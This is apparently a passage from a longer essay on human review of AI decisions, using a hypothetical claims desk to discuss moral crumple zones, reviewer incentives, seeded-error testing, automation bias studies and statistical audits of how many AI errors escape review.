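The Cigna doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial had not designed PxDx, but the doctor's name was on the letter. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, though that person may have had little control over it.

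Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had not been adequately trained for. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a system that relies on them to do so is itself flawed.

The operator may still be partly at fault. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching television on a phone. Investigators criticised the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention, a problem that replacing the driver would not have fixed.

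At the claims desk, reviewers miss about 8.5 errors a day even if all 11 of them do exactly what the firm asks. Over a working year of 220 days, each reviewer will approve about 170 wrong decisions. The firm accepted those errors when it chose 4.3 minutes per file, so it can't fairly discipline a reviewer for one of them as if the reviewer had been careless.

Several signs suggest that a reviewer is there to take the blame, and a firm can do something about each of them.

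| Sign | Change |
|---|---|
| The day's files need more minutes than the shift contains | Cap each reviewer's files and record the rest as unreviewed |
| The reviewer can't open the evidence behind a recommendation | Provide the original documents |
| A manager must agree before an override takes effect | Send disagreements to an independent second reviewer |
| Managers question overrides but never approvals | Examine a sample of both |
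| Reviewers never hear which approvals were wrong | Report escaped errors to them every month |
| An investigation stops at the person who signed | Also examine who chose the system, set the pace and planned the training |

The firm can also add a "not checked" button next to "approve" and "override". A reviewer who runs out of time can then pass a file on without vouching for it, and the manager gets a daily count of the decisions that nobody has reviewed. If a reviewer had enough time, the right documents and the power to object, but approved an obvious error without opening the file, the firm can reasonably hold them responsible.

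## Paying and rewarding reviewers for finding errors

A reviewer who has nine minutes, the fire report and the power to stop a refusal may still approve the file without reading it. Reading takes effort every time and only occasionally changes the outcome, so even a reviewer who isn't lazy or careless may be better off approving the file unread.

### When approving without checking makes sense

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or works the case out alone. A correct final answer earns a reward γ (gamma) and a wrong one costs a penalty β (beta). Working alone also costs effort λ (lambda), whatever the result. If the AI is right with probability a and the person would be right with probability h, the expected payoffs are:

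- accepting: aγ − (1 − a)β
- working alone: hγ − (1 − h)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when:

a ≥ h − λ/(γ + β)

The person's stakes, γ + β, are the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. With no effort cost, they would accept only an AI at least as accurate as they are. With an effort cost of 1 and stakes of 10, someone who would be right 90% of the time does best to accept an AI that is right 80% of the time. They already know both accuracy rates and reason correctly, so telling them more about the AI's accuracy would not change their choice.

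At the claims desk, a nine-minute check catches 83% of the AI's errors on refusals. This raises the share of correct decisions from 96% to about 99.3%, as long as reviewers don't change correct decisions to wrong ones. If the only choice is between nine minutes and none, the check is worth a reviewer's effort only if they would personally lose more than 9 ÷ 0.033, or about 270 minutes, from a wrong decision. The firm and the claimant together lose 800 minutes from a wrong refusal, but a salaried reviewer who never hears about it may lose nothing. If the AI were right on 99% of refusals, the check would be worth the reviewer's effort only if they would lose more than about 1,080 minutes from a wrong decision.

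*Automation*, an older report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that fits this account. Eighty students monitored simulated flight instruments, half of them with an aid that announced 94 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They relied on the aid even though they guessed that it announced only 81% of events, so overtrust is a poor explanation for their misses. They also scored slightly better overall than the students without it.

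### Why pay for accuracy becomes so expensive

A firm could motivate reviewers by paying them for correct decisions. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI makes fewer errors, checking changes the result less often, so the firm has to pay more for each correct result to make checking worthwhile. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

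Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. They make these assumptions:

- The AI is wrong with probability p, the error rate that Lijo's checking model calls q.
- The reviewer chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which the firm can't see. Each extra bit of effort costs the reviewer at least as much as the last and adds no more to the chance of catching an error. Full effort catches every error.
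- The reviewer never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
- The reviewer knows the pay rule, the AI's error rate and how effort affects the catch rate, and weighs expected pay against effort.
- Pay is never negative, and it depends only on which final answers are right, perhaps with some randomness such as spot checks.

Suppose first that pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and that the reviewer is indifferent to risk. To keep effort above a fixed minimum, expected pay per task must then be at least:

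C/p

Here C is a positive constant that depends on the minimum effort. This lower limit doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. If firms use more complicated rules, such as prizes for reaching an accuracy level or for agreeing with other reviewers, expected pay must be at least μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where μ describes how much the reviewer values money. For a reviewer who values every extra pound equally, the limit is C log(1/p), which grows much more slowly than C/p but still grows without bound as p approaches zero.

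A simple case shows where the money goes. Let effort e equal the chance of catching an error, and let it cost the reviewer e²/2. If the firm pays R for each correct answer, the reviewer's expected pay minus effort is:

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Reviewers increase their effort until its marginal cost, e, equals its marginal return, Rp, where R is the pay per correct answer and p is the AI's error rate. To get reviewers to catch half of the errors (e = 0.5), the firm must therefore pay 0.5/p per correct answer. That is 10 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 100 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

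The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per task. Nearly all the pay is for answers that the AI got right on its own. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who never looks collects 9.50 per task on average, and one who catches half the errors collects 9.75. At a 0.5% error rate, the same two reviewers collect 99.50 and 99.75.

The theorem does not apply if a firm pays only for confirmed catches, because such a bounty depends on the AI's answer as well as the final result. With a bounty of 10 at a 5% error rate, or 100 at 0.5%, the same reviewer would again catch half of the errors, at an expected cost of 0.25 per task. But at 0.5% the reviewer would earn the bounty only about once in 400 files, and people who dislike risk value such a rare prize at less than its average payout.

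The proof for complicated rules also requires a single rule to work at every error rate. If a firm knew its AI's exact error rate, it could pay only for accuracy above what the AI achieves alone, and the cost would stay limited. But if the AI is rarely wrong, the firm would have to recheck thousands of files to measure that difference.

Other economists have found the same mechanism. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment firms that pay staff for successful projects. A better machine makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so performance pay has to rise. Once the machine is good enough, the firm may earn more without the worker, even though the firm and the worker together earn less. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also model people who choose how much effort to make,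 and find that more AI assistance can lower productivity. These results are theoretical and depend on how well the assumptions describe real staff.

### A bonus for catching seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm show reviewers a wrong AI answer in a small share of cases and pay a bonus for each of these errors they correct. The firm picks the cases at random and already knows the right answers. If reviewers can't tell the planted errors from ordinary cases, their chance of a bonus no longer depends on how often the AI is really wrong.

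If the firm seeds errors in a share ρ (rho) of cases and offers a bonus b, the reviewer in the simple example chooses effort e = ρb. Seeding errors in 2% of cases and offering a bonus of 25 therefore gives the same effort, 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. The firm pays the bonus on 1% of cases, at an expected cost of 0.25 per task.

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay needed per correct answer | 10 | 100 |
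| Expected accuracy pay per task | 9.75 | 99.75 |
| Expected seeded-error bonus per task | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The firm pays the bonus on top of base pay and also has to prepare the test cases. It can alter a correct AI answer or reuse a real error that was already corrected. Real errors are harder to recognise as tests, but the firm may not have enough of them. If reviewers learn to spot some of the altered answers, they will put less effort into everything else. In the example, a reviewer who thinks an ordinary-looking file has a 1.6% chance of being seeded, instead of 2%, chooses an effort of 0.4. A reviewer who can recognise every seeded error before starting work has no reason to check the other files.

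Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers who labelled survey and protein data. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% for the survey data and 70% for the protein data. It still beat the alternatives when the reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. But these reviewers followed a formula, so the tests can't show how employees would respond.

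The model also omits false objections, which would be a serious problem at the claims desk. A reviewer who objected to all 200 refusals would catch every error, seeded or real, without reading anything, and would leave the second reviewers with 30 hours of work. The firm could deduct money for rejected objections, but that would break its promise not to penalise overrides made in good faith. Instead, it should pay the bonus only if the reviewer marks the page that shows the error, a step the review screen already includes.

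The firm should pay the same bonus for real errors as for seeded ones, so that reviewers are also rewarded for catching claims the AI wrongly refused. If it adds four seeded errors a day to the eight real ones among refusals, reviewers have 12 chances a day to earn a bonus. If the AI improves and makes only two real errors a day among refusals, they still have six chances, compared with two without seeding.

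### What bonuses did in experiments

Holstein and colleagues studied a different bonus, θ (theta), for correct answers that people reach without accepting the AI's. It changes the rule for accepting to:

a ≥ h + (θh − λ)/(γ + β)

A bonus of λ/h exactly offsets the reviewer's effort. For example, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time (h = 0.8) and whose effort costs 1 (λ = 1) would need a bonus of 1.25. With a smaller bonus, reviewers still accept the AI's answer too often, and with a larger one, they work alone even when the AI is better.

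Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on people by asking 180 participants to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves.

The researchers divided them into three groups of 60, with the same maximum earnings of £1.80. One group received 6p for each correct answer. Another received 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. The last group received 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p if they had correctly classified the photograph themselves and the AI had low confidence in its answer.

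| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, but the fixed bonus also encouraged people to say they would classify a photograph themselves, then submit the AI's answer and collect the bonus. In some cases they must have honestly agreed with the AI, but several participants admitted to doing it for the money. The seeded-error scheme avoids this problem because copying a wrong answer earns nothing.

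The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the photographs where people outperformed the AI. It also slowed people down, and Holstein and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the slowdown to greater mental load. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correctly judged photographs per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 with ordinary pay. A firm that has to decide every claim would need more staff to benefit from the extra accuracy.

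The effects on accuracy are less certain than the published p-values suggest. With 60 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.36 standard deviations to reach significance in an ordinary test. The overall differences from ordinary pay were only about 0.1, and the seven-point gain was 0.25. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants with more precise results, which is probably a large part of why the p-values are so small. The changes in acceptance and gaming were several times larger and are much more convincing.

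*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much bigger experiment, found that a bonus had no consistent effect. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, and half of them could win an extra £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have made little difference because it was small, because few people expected to win it, or because they were already doing their best.

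Lack of knowledge may also have limited what effort could achieve. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Time spent had almost no relation to accuracy. In the payment models, more effort catches more errors. That may not hold for a reviewer who doesn't understand the policy, so the firm should pay for training before it pays bonuses.

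Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. This fits Holstein's rule, because rejecting a figure took more effort. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

### Salaries, pride, promotion and blame

Most reviewers are employees on a fixed salary. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't capture careers, coworkers or professional commitment. Read literally, their rule implies that a reviewer whose pay never changes, and who faces no other consequences, will never check anything. Many salaried people do check, so they must have something else at stake.

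Pride in the work may motivate reviewers to find errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the difference, although experts also know more.

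Pride isn't always enough to keep reviewers attentive. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues were doing familiar work, and Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors too. Wharton says that professional norms can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Although that conclusion comes from an economic model, a firm would be unwise to assume otherwise. It can at least give reviewers a reason for pride by telling them what happened to the claimants whose refusals they stopped.

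The prospect of promotion could also give reviewers a stake in finding errors, but the number of real errors a reviewer catches varies by chance. At 4.3 minutes per file, a claims reviewer catches about 21 real errors in a month of 20 working days. By luck alone, an equally good reviewer will catch fewer than 17 or more than 25 in about one month out of three. A year of results is therefore a much fairer basis for promotion than a single month, which rewards luck.

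Fear of blame can make reviewers object too rarely. Suppose a firm reprimands every reviewer who wrongly objects, but traces only one in ten missed errors back to the person who approved the decision. If the reprimand is the same in both cases, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will object only when at least 91% sure that the AI is wrong. But a second review takes nine minutes and catching a mistaken refusal saves 790, so the firm benefits from an objection even when the chance of an error is only slightly above 1%.

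A bonus for catching errors partly offsets this fear, but it is simpler for managers to keep the firm's promise about good-faith overrides. Punishing approvals more harshly would be a poor substitute because it would give reviewers a reason to object to everything.

### Targets that discourage checking

Paying or praising reviewers for speed discourages careful checking. If the claims desk paid a fixed amount per file, a reviewer who spent one minute on each instead of 4.3 would earn more than four times as much per hour, but their catch rate would fall from 58% to 18%. A target has a similar effect even when pay doesn't depend on it, because time spent on a difficult file puts the reviewer behind. Cigna's monthly scorecards and the volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme both measured how much work reviewers finished, not whether they had checked it.

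The claims desk still needs to know how long reviews take so it can plan its staffing. It can use the average to decide how many reviewers to hire without ranking individuals by speed. If someone is much slower than the others, the manager should look at a few of their files before asking them to hurry, since they may be getting harder files or finding more errors.

An override quota rewards disagreement whether or not the AI is wrong, so it is a poor remedy for rubber-stamping. If the desk required reviewers to override 5% of its 1,000 daily decisions, they would have to override 50. They catch only about 11.5 real errors a day, so at least 38 of the overridden decisions would have been correct.

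A reviewer who works at the normal pace finds no error on about 35% of days, because few of their files contain one. Even with a minimum of one override per reviewer per day, they would have to invent an objection or miss the target on those days. A ceiling of 1% of files would require careful reviewers to let some errors through, because they find real errors in about 1.15% of files.

### Holding reviewers accountable for how they check

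A firm can also ask reviewers to explain how they reached a decision, instead of judging them by whether it was right. Psychologists call this "process accountability". It suits reviewers of accurate AI because results are a poor measure of their effort. At the claims desk, a reviewer who approves every claim without reading it will be right 98% of the time, but will struggle to explain which document settled a claim.

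Process accountability also weakens the contracting paradox's assumption that the firm can't see effort, because marked pages and records of opened documents show some of it. A reviewer can leave the fire report open without reading it, though, so a conversation about the file is a better test.

The evidence that rewarding reviewers for finding errors reduces automation bias is encouraging but limited. Some of the best comes from aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to create that feeling in professional pilots by imposing accountability on them, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer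 errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. The sample was small, and students may respond more to accountability than pilots, who already expect to answer for their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes only that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

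Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort and quality, but that people may make worse decisions when they anticipate what a third party wants. For example, a claims reviewer who knows that the manager likes refusals may prepare a good explanation for refusing.

The claims desk should therefore have someone outside the claims manager's team choose a few files at random each month, both approvals and overrides. The reviewer explains to that person which documents they opened, what decided the claim and what would have changed their mind. They should talk before either knows whether the decision was right, because otherwise a lucky guess will sound like good judgement. If each of the 11 reviewers spends 20 minutes a month on this with one colleague, it takes just over seven hours of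 staff time. At 590 minutes saved per catch, one more caught error a month would save more time than the conversations take.

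## Measuring whether the review catches anything

A reviewer who explains one file well in a monthly conversation may still miss most of the errors in the other 1,800 or so files they read that month. To know how many errors get through, a firm needs numbers, and it usually already has the override rate.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Suppose reviewers at the claims desk override 20 of the day's 1,000 decisions, or 2%. That rate fits very different situations.

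| | AI errors | Errors overridden | Correct decisions overridden | Escaped errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers read carefully | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewers override at random | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| The AI gets worse and reviewers tire | 60 | 12 | 8 | 48 |

The rate mixes three quantities that the firm would like to know separately. If the AI's error rate is q, then:

override rate = q × catch rate + (1 − q) × rate of false objections

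A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. The researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right or had stopped looking as hard.

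### The radiologists who disagreed with an AI in 2% of scans

More encouragingly, the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans and were right nearly nine times in ten. The figures come from research by Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*.

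Software from the company Aidoc checked 32,501 scans for lung clots and flagged suspected cases. Radiologists read the scans with the AI's result available and reported whether they saw a clot. According to the trade magazine RT, they agreed with the AI on 97.8% of scans. Expert chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist 88.7% of the time.

Review can be very useful even when the override rate is low. The radiologists found 483 positive cases that the AI missed, 15% of the total. But they were reading the scans themselves, which is far more work than approving a recommendation, and finding a clot in a scan that the AI hadn't flagged is an override only in a loose sense.

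The experts also looked only at disagreements, so they didn't count clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The published finding that radiologists using the AI detected 99.2% of clots leaves those clots out of the total. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that Goldberg-Stein said at a 2024 conference that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy. In that earlier version of the analysis, the radiologists were right in only 77% of 708 disagreements. Both versions covered the same number of scans, so the later figure presumably differs because the disputed cases were reclassified.

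In other radiology studies, the rate of disagreement was a poor guide to who was right. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), radiologists with AI support differed from the AI on 144 of 1,143 possible fractures. The AI alone was right on 1,075 and the radiologists on 1,067, so the radiologists were right in 68 of the disagreements and the AI in 76. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) describes a tool whose output differed from the radiology report in 546 of 650 examinations. An expert agreed with the report in all but two of those cases.

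| | Disagreement rate | Radiologist right when they disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lung clots | 2.2% | 89% |
| Fractures | 12.6% | 47% |
| Lung nodules | 84.0% | 99.6% |

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of mammograms, radiologists who disagreed with the AI were wrong 70% of the time.

A reviewer whose objections are nearly always right may still have a poor catch rate. Someone at the claims desk who objected to only one blatant error a day would be right every time but miss the other 19. To find those 19, the firm has to check the decisions that nobody questioned.

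### Seeded errors and airport screening

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to put known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which X-ray software adds fictional threats to images of passengers' bags and records which ones the screeners catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

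Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of projected threats. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images. The ratings suggested that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, but some of the 88% may come from screeners who recognised a fake, so the hit rate for real weapons could be lower.

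Poor administration can undermine a testing programme, as it did in US airport screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that airports sent incomplete projection results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) every year from 2009 to 2014 because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. The TSA also did not analyse the results it did receive for national trends. In a separate programme, role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. The TSA concluded in 2015 that the recorded pass rates were probably higher than screeners' true performance, and it hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. A claims firm should have its results recorded automatically and have someone outside the review team repeat some of the tests.

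Real bombs are too rare for an airport to check whether projection helps screeners find them, so the best evidence comes from laboratories. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter hidden among similar ones. The letter was rarely present, and people tend to miss rare targets. When the researchers added trials that always contained a target and showed students the answer afterwards, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. In one experiment with 32 students, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

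False alarms didn't rise noticeably, but they were so rare that a small increase would have been easy to miss. The benefit also depended on what the researchers seeded. When students had to look for two different letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A claims firm that seeds only refusals based on blank boxes may therefore train its reviewers to look for blank boxes, which would raise its measured catch rate even if they kept missing duplicate payments.

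### How to seed errors at a claims desk

The firm can set up seeding in seven steps:

1. Collect real errors from audits, appeals and complaints, and seed each kind roughly as often as it occurs. Include subtle errors as well as obvious ones.
2. Copy a closed claim, replace the names and dates, and attach the wrong recommendation. Leave the evidence intact, so that the error is visible to anyone who reads the right page.
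3. Have two experienced adjusters work through the file separately. If they don't both find the same error, discard it.
4. Put the file's number on a block list inside the systems that send letters and make payments. The reviewer's screen shouldn't show it.
5. Release the files at random times, to all reviewers, including at the end of a shift.
6. Tell the reviewer as soon as they have decided, and show them the page that settles the claim.
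7. At the end of each day, check that every seeded file has left the queue, the accounts and any data used to train the AI.

The adjusters' check matters because a badly made planted error can't show whether the review works. In *EduPanel*, a study of AI-scored teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had to discard eight of their 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or nobody could verify the error from the video alone.

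To test whether the seeded files look real, the firm can mix ten of them with ten ordinary files and ask an adjuster who hasn't seen any of them to pick out the fakes. If the adjuster does much better than chance, the adjuster is recognizing the fakes by something other than the error, such as a strange file number or a missing photograph.

A copied claim is safer to seed than a live one because no customer is waiting for the result. Before using any seeded files, the firm should approve a few as a test and confirm that the block list stops the letter and the payment. Otherwise, the firm could harm a customer by sending them a refusal created only to test its staff.

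Reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains seeded errors, roughly how many there are, who sees the results and what happens to someone who misses them. The firm needs to hide only which files contain the errors. The experts in the teaching-video study didn't know about the planted errors, which may be acceptable in a short experiment but would look like a trap in a permanent job. Telling reviewers about the errors may also improve the review. Becker and colleagues concluded that their extra trials worked because people came to expect targets more often, and feedback alone did not explain the gain. If the firm pays bonuses for catching seeded errors, it should explain the bonus rules at the same time.

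### Catch rates, false alarms and d′

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every error by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a reviewer tells right decisions from wrong ones and how readily the reviewer objects.

The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is:

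d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell correct decisions from incorrect ones at all.

The teaching-video study supplies both rates. Twelve experts scored 12 videos on ten criteria, then saw the AI's scores and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong. The experts rejected 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, so:

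d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.1

A d′ of 1.1 implies that a planted error looks more suspicious than a correct score about 79% of the time. In the experts' ratings, it did so 77% of the time, so the bell-curve assumption seems reasonable here. But the study is small, and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, set the correct scores.

Suppose a claims reviewer with the same ability reads the day's 200 refusals, eight of which are wrong. A stricter reviewer objects on weaker suspicion than a laxer one.

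| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Errors caught out of 8 | Correct refusals questioned out of 192 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 18% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 44% | 3.5 | 19 |
| 20% | 61% | 4.9 | 38 |
| 30% | 73% | 5.8 | 58 |

Moving from a 10% to a 20% false-alarm rate sends about 21 more files a day to the second reviewer, who needs just over three hours to check them. It also catches about 1.4 more wrong refusals, which saves about 18 hours if the second reviewer settles them correctly. A claims desk should therefore want fairly strict reviewers. An airport might decide otherwise, because it would have to search 20% of harmless bags by hand.

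A stricter reviewer misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Better documents, more time or better training can raise d′ itself, which is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. At a d′ of 2, the reviewer would catch 76% of the errors at the same 10% false-alarm rate. The claims desk's plan for refusals assumed an 83% catch rate, which would take a d′ of about 2.6 at a 5% false-alarm rate. The firm shouldn't count on a d′ that high until it has measured it.

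Reviewers tend to become laxer when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change consistently. Small studies found larger increases in reluctance, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

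The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. The claims desk should therefore give reviewers immediate feedback on seeded errors but not congratulate them after each correct approval.

A manager can use these two rates to diagnose a problem. If catches and false alarms both fall, reviewers have probably become more reluctant to object, and the manager can remind them how little effort a second review takes. If catches fall while false alarms hold steady or rise, reviewers have become worse at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones, perhaps because they are tired or because the AI makes a new kind of mistake.

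### Estimating how many errors escape

In the version of the claims desk where every decision gets 4.3 minutes, reviewers catch 58% of the seeded errors and correct 12 real ones on an average day. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the AI makes about 21 real errors a day (12 ÷ 0.58), and reviewers miss about nine of them.

The estimate depends heavily on seeded errors being as hard to catch as real ones. Dong and colleagues found that experts caught 55% of planted errors when the score was wrong by four points but only 29% when it was wrong by two. If the claims desk's real errors are subtler than its seeded ones, and reviewers catch only 40% of the real ones, then the 12 they caught imply that 30 occurred and 18 escaped. Seeded errors that are too obvious make the review look more effective and the AI look more accurate than they are.

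Chance also affects the result. With 95 seeded errors, a measured catch rate of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 68%. The firm can therefore say that six to 13 errors escape each day, still assuming equal difficulty.

The number 95 comes from a standard formula for comparing two periods. Suppose the firm wants to notice if its catch rate falls from p₁ = 60% to p₂ = 40%. The number of seeded errors it needs in each period is about:

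n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the firm would need about 385.

Seeding 95 errors over a month of 20 working days means about five a day. If each one takes half an hour to prepare and 4.3 minutes to review, the programme takes about 54 hours a month, equal to just under 4% of the time the desk spends on review.

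The monthly result can be used to assess the team but not individual reviewers, because each of the 11 sees only about nine seeded errors a month. Even if all of them had a true catch rate of 60%, at least one would catch three or fewer of the nine in about two months out of three. As with promotion, the firm should judge individuals on a year's results, which cover roughly 100 seeded errors per reviewer.

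### Auditing approved decisions

Seeding can measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed, but a sampling audit can reveal others. The auditor draws approved decisions at random from the whole month, works through the original documents without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's answer, and compares the results. The auditor should draw the sample while the firm can still correct any mistakes.

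If an audit of 300 approvals finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals are wrong. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The rule works because, if 1% of approvals were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

The auditor can miss errors too. If the auditor notices 80% of them, the audit supports a limit of only about 1.25%. Under the model used so far, finding 80% takes about eight minutes per file, so the audit needs 40 hours a month.

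About 0.86% of this claims desk's approvals are wrong, so a perfect auditor should expect to find two or three errors in a sample of 300, and finding none would be slightly lucky. If the reviewers stopped reading altogether, the auditor should expect six. Chance can obscure a difference that small, so a monthly audit of this size would be slow to reveal that reviewers had stopped reading. It is much better for showing the firm what kinds of errors escape review, which helps it choose which errors to seed next.

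A blind second review is similar but starts before anyone has approved the file. The firm sends a random selection of new files to two reviewers, and neither knows about the other. Where they disagree, a third person decides. The firm can then use the overlap between the errors they found to estimate how many both missed, a method ecologists use to count fish. If each reviewer finds 12 errors in 1,000 files and seven are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 12 ÷ 7, or about 21. Together they found 17, so both missed about four.

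This estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss mistakes independently. The true number is usually higher, because a reviewer is more likely to miss a mistake that the other has missed. The method also takes a lot of time. Duplicating the review of 50 files a day takes more than three and a half hours, and at that rate the firm needs a month to reach 1,000 files.

### Later outcomes, appeals and time

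Some errors are discovered later, when a claimant appeals, a repair bill arrives, or a patient comes back. These cases involve real consequences, a great advantage over seeded errors, but they rarely give a complete count.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at the 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) who had another scan within 30 days. These patients were not a random sample. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist might have been wrong the first time, or treatment might have dissolved the clot. A firm has the same difficulty when it settles an appeal out of goodwill, because the payment doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

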